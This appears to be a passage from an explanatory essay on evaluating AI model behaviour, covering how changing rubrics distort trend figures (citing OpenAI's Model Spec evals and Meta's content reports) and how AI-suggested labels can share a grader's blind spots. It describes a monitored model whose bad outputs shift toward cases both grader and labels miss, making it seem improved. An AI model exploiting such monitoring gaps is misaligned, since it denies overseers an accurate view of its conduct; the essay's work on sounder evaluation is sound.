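| January's rubric for both months | 2.0% | 1.5% | Down 25% |

The first row shows that the behavior the company now calls overselling has become more common, which an engineer deciding what to fix next needs to know. The second row gives the rate at which the model broke the rules in force at the time, which is the fairer basis for judging whether the January release met its own standard. That rate can't show whether the model improved, because 0.6 points of the 1.1-point fall come from the narrower definition. Diagnosing drift requires using the same rubric for both months, and because the first and third rows conflict, the company should publish both.

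OpenAI has applied its current standard to older models. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six models against the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. Guo and Wolfe say some increase was to be expected, because the document had changed since the older models were trained. The scores measure how well each model meets OpenAI's present wishes, so they don't show how often GPT-4o broke the rules of its own time.

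Meta's content reports show what can happen when the standard changes between reports. In early 2025, the company narrowed its definition of hate speech to leave out some content expressing inferiority or exclusion, according to The Hans India's *Meta’s Policy Shift Sparks Surge in Harmful Content Across Facebook*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) then described the prevalence of violating content as "largely unchanged for most problem areas". But Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes an outside count in which targeted expressions of hate rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the change.

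A narrower definition could explain part of that contrast, but the outside count used a different sample, and Meta had also reduced its proactive enforcement. SMEX, a digital rights group, reports that Meta's Oversight Board has asked that changes in the company's enforcement priorities be "comparable over time". Applying both definitions to a sample of posts from each period would show how much the definition mattered.

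### Labels made with AI help

Companies can save reviewers' time by having a language model suggest labels, but this assistant may miss the same cases as the grader. Suppose a labelled sample contains 100 bad outputs, the grader flags 80 of them, and reviewers accept every suggestion the assistant makes. One assistant might miss a fifth of the bad outputs, whether or not the grader flagged them. Another might find all 80 that the grader flagged but only four of the 20 that the grader missed.

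| How people label | Labelled bad | Also flagged by the grader | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Assistant with unrelated misses | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Assistant with the grader's blind spots | 84 | 80 | 95% |

The second assistant makes the grader look much better than it is and leaves less evidence of the problem. With the first assistant, experts who reviewed every disagreement between the labels and the grader would recover 16 of the 20 bad outputs missing from the labels. With the second, they would recover none of the 16 missing, because both the grader and the labels mark them as clean. If the monitored model's behavior shifted toward the kind of bad output that both miss, the flag rate and the labelled rate would fall together, and the model would seem to have improved.

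Real reviewers don't accept every suggestion, but suggestions influence them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that when annotators saw a language model's suggested labels for a subjective task, the overlap between their labels and the model's rose by 40% or more. All five annotators were also more likely to agree when the suggestions were filled in. Some suggestions may have been right, but greater agreement among assisted reviewers is weak evidence of accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives a similar warning about agreement among model judges.

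These roles overlapped closely in the Model Spec test. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts and rubrics, and GPT-5 Thinking both graded the answers and received the highest score. This overlap doesn't prove bias, since researchers reviewed every prompt and rubric and checked the rubrics against human-labelled example answers. Grading the answers with a model from another company would be a useful further check.

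AI help can still improve labels if people judge first. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's answer only after giving their own, and the model found several examples that people had overlooked. A company that stores both the first and the final label can measure how often the assistant changes people's minds. It should also have people label a random share of outputs without help, including outputs that both the grader and the assistant would pass.
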